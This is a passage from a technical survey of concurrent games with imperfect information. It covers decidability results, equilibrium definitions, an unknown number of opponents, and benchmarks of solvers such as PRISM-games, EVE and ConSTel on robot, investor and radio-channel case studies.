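The problem is decidable if every coalition in the formula has only one member. In this model, the player who moves can change only the labels that player sees, and the available changes depend only on those labels. An algorithm can therefore treat each combination of visible labels as a vertex of an ordinary two-player game. With 30 visible labels, that game can have about a billion vertices. The problem is EXPTIME-complete even for a fixed formula, so any algorithm that solves it needs exponential time in the worst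 case.

Whether an equilibrium exists in which certain players win is also undecidable. Bouyer gives two cooperating players a common objective and a third player the opposite one. An equilibrium in which the first two win exists exactly if they have strategies that win against every strategy of the third. An algorithm that decides whether such an equilibrium exists would therefore solve the coalition problem, which is undecidable. The coalition problem is decidable if the coalition's members can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees.

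### Several possible transition functions

Players may know the current vertex but not what their actions do. Almagor and Guendelman describe a router with two ports that serves two processes. Each process can send or wait, and if both send, the router serves port 1. The processes know these rules, but not which port each of them has. Their strategies depend only on the vertices visited, so a pair of strategies produces one play for each assignment of ports. With k processes and k ports there are k! assignments, about 3.6 million for ten processes.

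Each process wins if the router serves it infinitely often. If the process on port 1 could observe its port, it could win by always sending, and the other process would lose. If neither process can observe its port, they can take turns sending, and both then win whichever port each one has.

A player can now win under some assignments and lose under others, so it is less clear what counts as a profitable deviation. Almagor and Guendelman study two definitions of equilibrium. In a conservative equilibrium, no player can deviate to win under an additional assignment while keeping all current wins. In a greedy equilibrium, no player can deviate to win under an assignment where that player currently loses, even by giving up other wins. Taking turns satisfies both definitions. If both processes always send, each wins only when it has port 1. This also satisfies both definitions, because a process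 on port 2 cannot win while the other always sends.

Every greedy equilibrium is conservative, but the converse is false. Suppose a single player has to press one of two buttons, and the transition function determines which one works. Either choice is a conservative equilibrium, since the player cannot win in both cases, but it is not a greedy one, because pressing the other button would win in the case that is now lost.

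Almagor and Guendelman prove that an algorithm can decide whether a game with parity objectives has an equilibrium of either kind. The suspect game does not seem to extend to this setting, and they use a different method.

### An unknown number of opponents

A device on a shared channel may also not know how many other devices use the channel. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet, 2026) studies games in which one player, Eve, faces k opponents without knowing k. The next vertex depends on k and all the players' actions. Eve needs a single strategy that reaches a target for every k ≥ 1, even if the opponents coordinate perfectly.

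Suppose Eve faces two doors and doesn't know the number of opponents, k. Door A leads to the target if k = 1, door B leads there if k ≥ 2, and the wrong door leads to a dead end. She cannot win without more information. If she can first take a test that leads to one vertex for k = 1 and to another for k ≥ 2, she learns which door to choose. But the test doesn't help if several opponents can pretend to be one, because she could then reach the first vertex for any k.

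The knowledge game makes this reasoning systematic. Each position consists of a vertex and the set K of numbers still possible. When Eve takes an action and the token moves to w, she removes from K every number for which that step was impossible. A second player, Adam, chooses among the possible steps on behalf of all the opponents. Eve wins the original game exactly if she wins this two-player game starting with all positive numbers in K.

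The knowledge game can be exponentially large, but deciding whether Eve wins is only PSPACE-complete. Each edge of the game is possible for a certain set of numbers. K shrinks only when the token takes an edge whose set Eve has not yet used, so it can shrink at most as often as there are edges. While K stays the same, a winning strategy never has to visit a vertex twice. A search therefore needs to follow only plays of polynomial length, which takes polynomial memory.

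In October 2026, Bertrand and colleagues replaced this search with a method that computes all of Eve's winning positions. It uses the fact that knowing more never hurts her: if she wins with K, she also wins with every smaller set. An algorithm therefore only has to store the largest winning sets at each vertex. These sets form an antichain, which means that none of them contains another. In the example they are:

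| Vertex | Largest sets with which Eve wins |
|---|---|
| target | {1, 2, 3, …} |
| before the doors | {1} and {2, 3, …} |
| before the reliable test | {1, 2, 3, …} |
| before a test the opponents can fake | {1} and {2, 3, …} |
| dead end | none |

The computation works backwards from the target. For each vertex and action, it finds the largest knowledge sets for which every step leads to a position that is already winning, then discards sets that lie inside others. One version first lists all the knowledge sets that can occur, while the other generates them only as needed. The result also shows how much Eve would have to know to win from a vertex where she cannot win yet.

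### Which theorems carry over

Since vertices can record actions, an algorithm for games with hidden actions also solves games with visible ones. Hardness and undecidability proofs instead carry over from visible to hidden actions. The three-player undecidability result for randomised strategies assumes hidden actions, so it does not automatically hold for players who see everything.

In turn-based deterministic games, the two definitions agree as long as different actions lead to different vertices, because players can then infer each action from the next vertex. The existence of pure equilibria in turn-based limit-average games and the undecidability result for 14 players therefore hold under either definition.

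Pure equilibria also survive when players learn more about past actions. Players who do not deviate can ignore the extra information. It does not help a deviator either, because each deviation against fixed pure strategies produces a single play, and a strategy based only on the vertices visited can prescribe the same actions along that play. Pure equilibria may not survive when players learn less, as the defection game shows.

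Hiding actions usually makes no difference when there are two opposed sides. Positional strategies are enough for ATL, and stationary strategies come arbitrarily close to the value for discounted and reachability payoffs. Martin's theorem also holds with hidden actions if payoffs depend only on the vertices. In his proof, player 1 can announce a promise for each possible next vertex instead of each pair of actions, and the resulting strategies depend only on past vertices.

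If rewards depend on actions, hiding the actions can make a player lose a guarantee. In the Big Match, player 1 can guarantee a payoff close to 1/2 by keeping count of player 2's picks. But suppose a single vertex represents the undecided game, and player 1 sees neither the picks nor the rewards. Player 1 can then base the guesses only on the round number, and no such strategy guarantees more than 0.

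The proofs of ε-equilibria for several players depend more on what players observe. Those that detect deviations by counting actions do not apply to players who see only vertices, unless the vertices reveal enough about the actions.

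## Tests of software on example games

Several programs can solve concurrent games, but each accepts only some kinds of game. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, found little software for objectives such as Büchi. Mocha, an early tool that checked ATL formulas, no longer seems to be available. Five other tools handle the following concurrent games:

| Tool | Transitions | Questions |
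|---|---|---|
| GAVS+ (2011) | deterministic | reachability |
| PRALINE (2013) | deterministic | pure Nash equilibria |
| EVE (2018) | deterministic | pure Nash equilibria for goals in temporal logic |
| PRISM-games 3.0 (2020) | random | values and equilibria for probabilities and expected rewards |
| ConSTel (2026) | deterministic | winning with probability 1 for safety, Büchi and co-Büchi |

PRISM-games could solve only turn-based games until Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) extended it to concurrent games in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*. They tested the new version on eight case studies.

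### Two robots on a grid

In one case study, the players are two robots that start in opposite corners of a square grid. Each robot's goal is the corner where the other started. A robot's actions are to move one cell diagonally, horizontally or vertically towards its goal. A vertex of the game records the cells of both robots. Obstacles make the transitions random. For example, an attempt to move north-west succeeds with probability 3/4 and takes the robot north or west instead with probability 1/8 each. A robot's payoff is 1 if it reaches its goal without a crash and 0 otherwise.

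On a 3 × 3 grid, the robots can crash in the first step only if both land in the centre. The probability depends on both choices:

| | Robot 2 aims for the centre | Robot 2 aims south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 aims for the centre | 9/16 | 3/32 |
| Robot 1 aims north | 3/32 | 1/64 |

The user describes each robot as a module with a few variables and rules for changing them. PRISM-games then builds the whole game, which has 226 vertices and 6,610 transitions for a 4 × 4 grid. In each round of value iteration, it solves one matrix game per vertex by linear programming. If robot 2 does everything it can to stop robot 1, robot 1 can succeed with probability 0.912 on a 5 × 5 grid, 0.939 on a 10 × 10 grid and 0.958 on a 20 × 20 grid.

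These numbers apply when robot 2 is hostile. If each robot has its own payoff, PRISM-games looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total payoff. On grids 4 × 4 or larger, both robots then reach their goals with probability 1.

A deadline makes cooperation harder. If the robots have barely enough time, both must take the diagonal, and on grids with an odd side length they are likely to meet in the centre. With slightly more time, in the best equilibrium on these grids, one robot takes the diagonal and the other takes a detour. If both took the diagonal, either would gain by avoiding the likely crash, and if both took a detour, either would gain by taking the shorter route.

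On grids with an even side length, two robots on the diagonal swap places in the middle. The model does not count this as a crash because the robots never occupy the same cell at the same time. Real robots would collide, so the computed probabilities are too optimistic for them.

### Two investors and a market

Another case study has two investors and a market as its players. Each month, the investors decide whether to invest, and the market decides whom to bar. It cannot bar anyone in the first month or the same investor two months in a row. Share prices change at random. An investor's payoff is the profit from cashing in, which is lower if both investors cash in during the same month.

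Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed what the first investor can guarantee over three months if the second investor and the market work against it. In a turn-based version, the first investor does best by investing at once, for an expected profit of 3.75. With simultaneous moves, the second investor can no longer be sure of cashing in at the same time, and the first can guarantee an expected profit of about 4.33. To do so, it invests in the first month with probability 0.49. In the second month, it invests for certain if the other investor has cashed in, and with probability about 0.96 otherwise. In the third month, it always invests.

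With a single investor, simultaneous moves do not change the answer, because the market can work out when investing is best without seeing the investor's choice.

### Sizes and running times

These are some of the results for PRISM-games, excluding the time to build the game:

| Game | Vertices | Transitions | Computed answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection, 200 rounds | 600 | 3,983 | lowest expected damage | 7.5 seconds |
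| Robots, 16 × 16 grid | 65,026 | 4.2 million | robot 1's expected steps against a hostile robot 2 | 104 seconds |
| Robots, 16 × 16 grid | 65,026 | 4.2 million | equilibrium with the fewest expected steps in total | 55 minutes |
| Three users of a radio channel | 3.3 million | 17.8 million | expected time for two users to send | 69 minutes |

In the last game, the users follow the Aloha protocol, which makes them wait for a random number of slots after a failed attempt. This game is large, but at most of its vertices no player has a choice. When players have choices at almost every vertex, PRISM-games can compute values within two hours only for games with up to hundreds of thousands of vertices, and equilibria only for games with up to tens of thousands.

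Computing equilibria takes longer because the program must find every equilibrium of the one-round game at a vertex before it can pick the one with the highest total payoff. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested this step separately. For a random game with 16 actions per player, the faster of two solvers found all 81 equilibria in 40 minutes, while the other did not finish within two hours. One game with 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria and took the faster solver 106 minutes. In the case studies on equilibria, no side has more than four actions.

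The 2020 version computes equilibria only between two players or two coalitions. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method to more than two coalitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes support for correlated equilibria, which the program can find by linear programming.

### Equilibria for temporal-logic goals

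EVE takes a system of separate modules and a temporal-logic goal for each player. It determines whether the system has a pure Nash equilibrium, and whether a given formula holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. It does this by translating these questions into parity games.

In EVE, which Gutierrez and colleagues built, strategies depend on past actions rather than vertices, so merging bisimilar vertices does not change the tool's results. According to *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), PRALINE and another tool, MCMAS, may find an equilibrium in one of two bisimilar systems but not in the other. PRALINE also does not accept goals in linear temporal logic.

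### Strategy templates

ConSTel, the tool by Anand and colleagues, returns a set of rules, called a template, that describes infinitely many winning strategies, whereas most solvers return a single strategy. The rules list actions the player must never take, actions the player must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions to which the player must keep assigning enough probability.

In the frequency-hopping game, for example, a template for device 1 would forbid switching to the shared channel and require sending on both A and B with positive probability, but would not fix those probabilities. If device 1 detects that device 2 usually jams B, it can send on A more often without losing its guarantee.

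Anand and colleagues knew of no large collection of concurrent games to test their tool on, so they converted 171 small turn-based games from SYNTCOMP, a competition for program synthesis tools. They merged each move of player 1 with player 2's reply into one simultaneous step. Because player 2 now chooses without seeing player 1's move, the new games no longer describe the original systems.

For comparison, PeSTel, an earlier template tool, was run on the original turn-based games. It was often faster than ConSTel by orders of magnitude, especially on larger games. Simultaneous moves explain only part of the gap, since ConSTel is a prototype written in Python.

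Templates also allow objectives to be added later by combining their rules. If the rules conflict, for example because one objective requires an action that another forbids, the method gives no answer, even though the player may still be able to meet both objectives. Anand and colleagues tested this on four games with 26 to 55 vertices and randomly chosen objectives. When they added one Büchi objective to another, at most 36 per cent of attempts failed, whatever the new objective's size. Conflicts were more common with co-Büchi objectives or when several objectives were added.

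In a final test, a simulated robot had to enter a marked cell without a second robot. With fixed equal probabilities, it needed about three steps on average. When it adjusted its probabilities to the second robot's behaviour, it was noticeably faster against some opponents.

### Teams without a shared coin

PRISM-games treats a coalition as a single player, which implicitly gives its members a shared source of randomness. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with a game in which two robots push an object to the left or right while an opponent opens one of two doors. The robots win if both push towards the open door, try again if both push towards the closed door, and break the object if they push in different directions.

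If the robots share a hidden coin, they always push the same way and win with probability 1. If they toss separate fair coins, in each round they win with probability 1/4 and the object breaks with probability 1/2, so their overall probability of winning is 1/3. No other independent strategies guarantee a higher probability.

Brice and colleagues wrote solvers for such teams and tested them on three kinds of game, two of them adapted from PRISM-games. Their first method turns the whole game into one system of polynomial inequalities. It could not solve even small games within the ten-minute limit. Value iteration with a fast numerical optimiser at each vertex solved the largest games. The optimiser can miss the best joint choice at a vertex, so the result is only a lower bound. The bound was close to the exact value wherever they could compare the two.

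Deciding whether such a team can win with probability 1 is NP-complete, whereas a quadratic-time algorithm can decide this for teams with a shared coin. A solver for logical formulas still solved the NP-complete problem for games with more than 97,000 transitions.

### Worst cases in theory and in practice

When PRISM-games computes values for two opposed sides, value iteration takes at most 362 iterations in the case studies. The doubly exponential running times of value iteration on Purgatory don't appear in these tests. Many of the games have a built-in end. For example, the intrusion game with 200 rounds needs 201 iterations, and a radio-jamming game with 12 slots needs 13. In the Aloha game, iterations rise from 58 to 362 as the longest possible wait grows from 3 to 63 slots.

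The tests also revealed no games that lack an equilibrium. Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked how much a player could gain by deviating from each equilibrium they computed for games without a time limit, and the gain was always zero. But PRISM-games excludes many difficult games. If the payoffs are expected rewards, for example, every combination of strategies must reach the target with probability 1. The snowball game does not meet this condition, because the runner can hide forever while the thrower waits.

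Bertrand and colleagues deliberately included hard cases, testing their algorithms for an unknown number of opponents partly on games built from logical formulas, as in the proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard. On these games, the older search timed out at much smaller sizes than the new methods. On artificial games that Eve can win, the older search was faster, though it solves the problem for only one starting vertex. The largest test games had 126 vertices, with up to 32,768 possible knowledge sets at each.

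Tiny probabilities can make values change so slowly that a numerical tool stops too early. Brice and colleagues stop when no value changes by more than 0.0001 in a round. In the battery game, this rule would stop value iteration at 0.990 for position (1, 1), where the correct value is 1.

The error is much larger for Purgatory. If Hansen and colleagues had stopped their seven-terrace experiment once the gain at terrace 1 fell below 0.0001, they would have got an answer of at most 0.134 instead of 1.

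In that experiment, running more iterations eventually required more precision than floating-point numbers have. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that rounding can also affect the one-round games, especially when players have separate payoffs, and suggest using arbitrary-precision numbers.

A certified error bound would at least show that an answer is unreliable. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) develops a stopping criterion for two opposed sides, and Brice and colleagues hope to extend this kind of criterion to teams.

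### How far the measurements carry

Each tool's developers chose its test games, and later papers often reuse the same ones. Good results on robots and radio channels may therefore be weak evidence of how the tools perform on other systems. Most of the test games have two or three players. The PRISM-games case studies have at most seven, in a network where a user deals with several service providers, and even there the program divides the players into two opposing sides. Running times from different papers are hard to compare because the computers and time limits differ.

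The answers can be sensitive to small errors in the model. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) replace exact transition probabilities with intervals and assume that an adversary picks the worst values. On a 12 × 12 grid with a limit of 12 steps, the two robots' success probabilities add up to 0.49 in the best equilibrium. If each transition probability may be off by 0.01, the guaranteed total falls to 0.40.

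For two opposed sides, this extra safety at most roughly doubles the running time. For an Aloha game with 2.2 million vertices, the time even fell from 78 to 71 minutes because the values converged in fewer iterations. The slowdown is much greater for equilibria, where the robot example took 48 minutes instead of 9 seconds. He and Parker also show that there may be no combination of strategies that is an equilibrium for all probabilities in the intervals, even if every game with exact probabilities has one.
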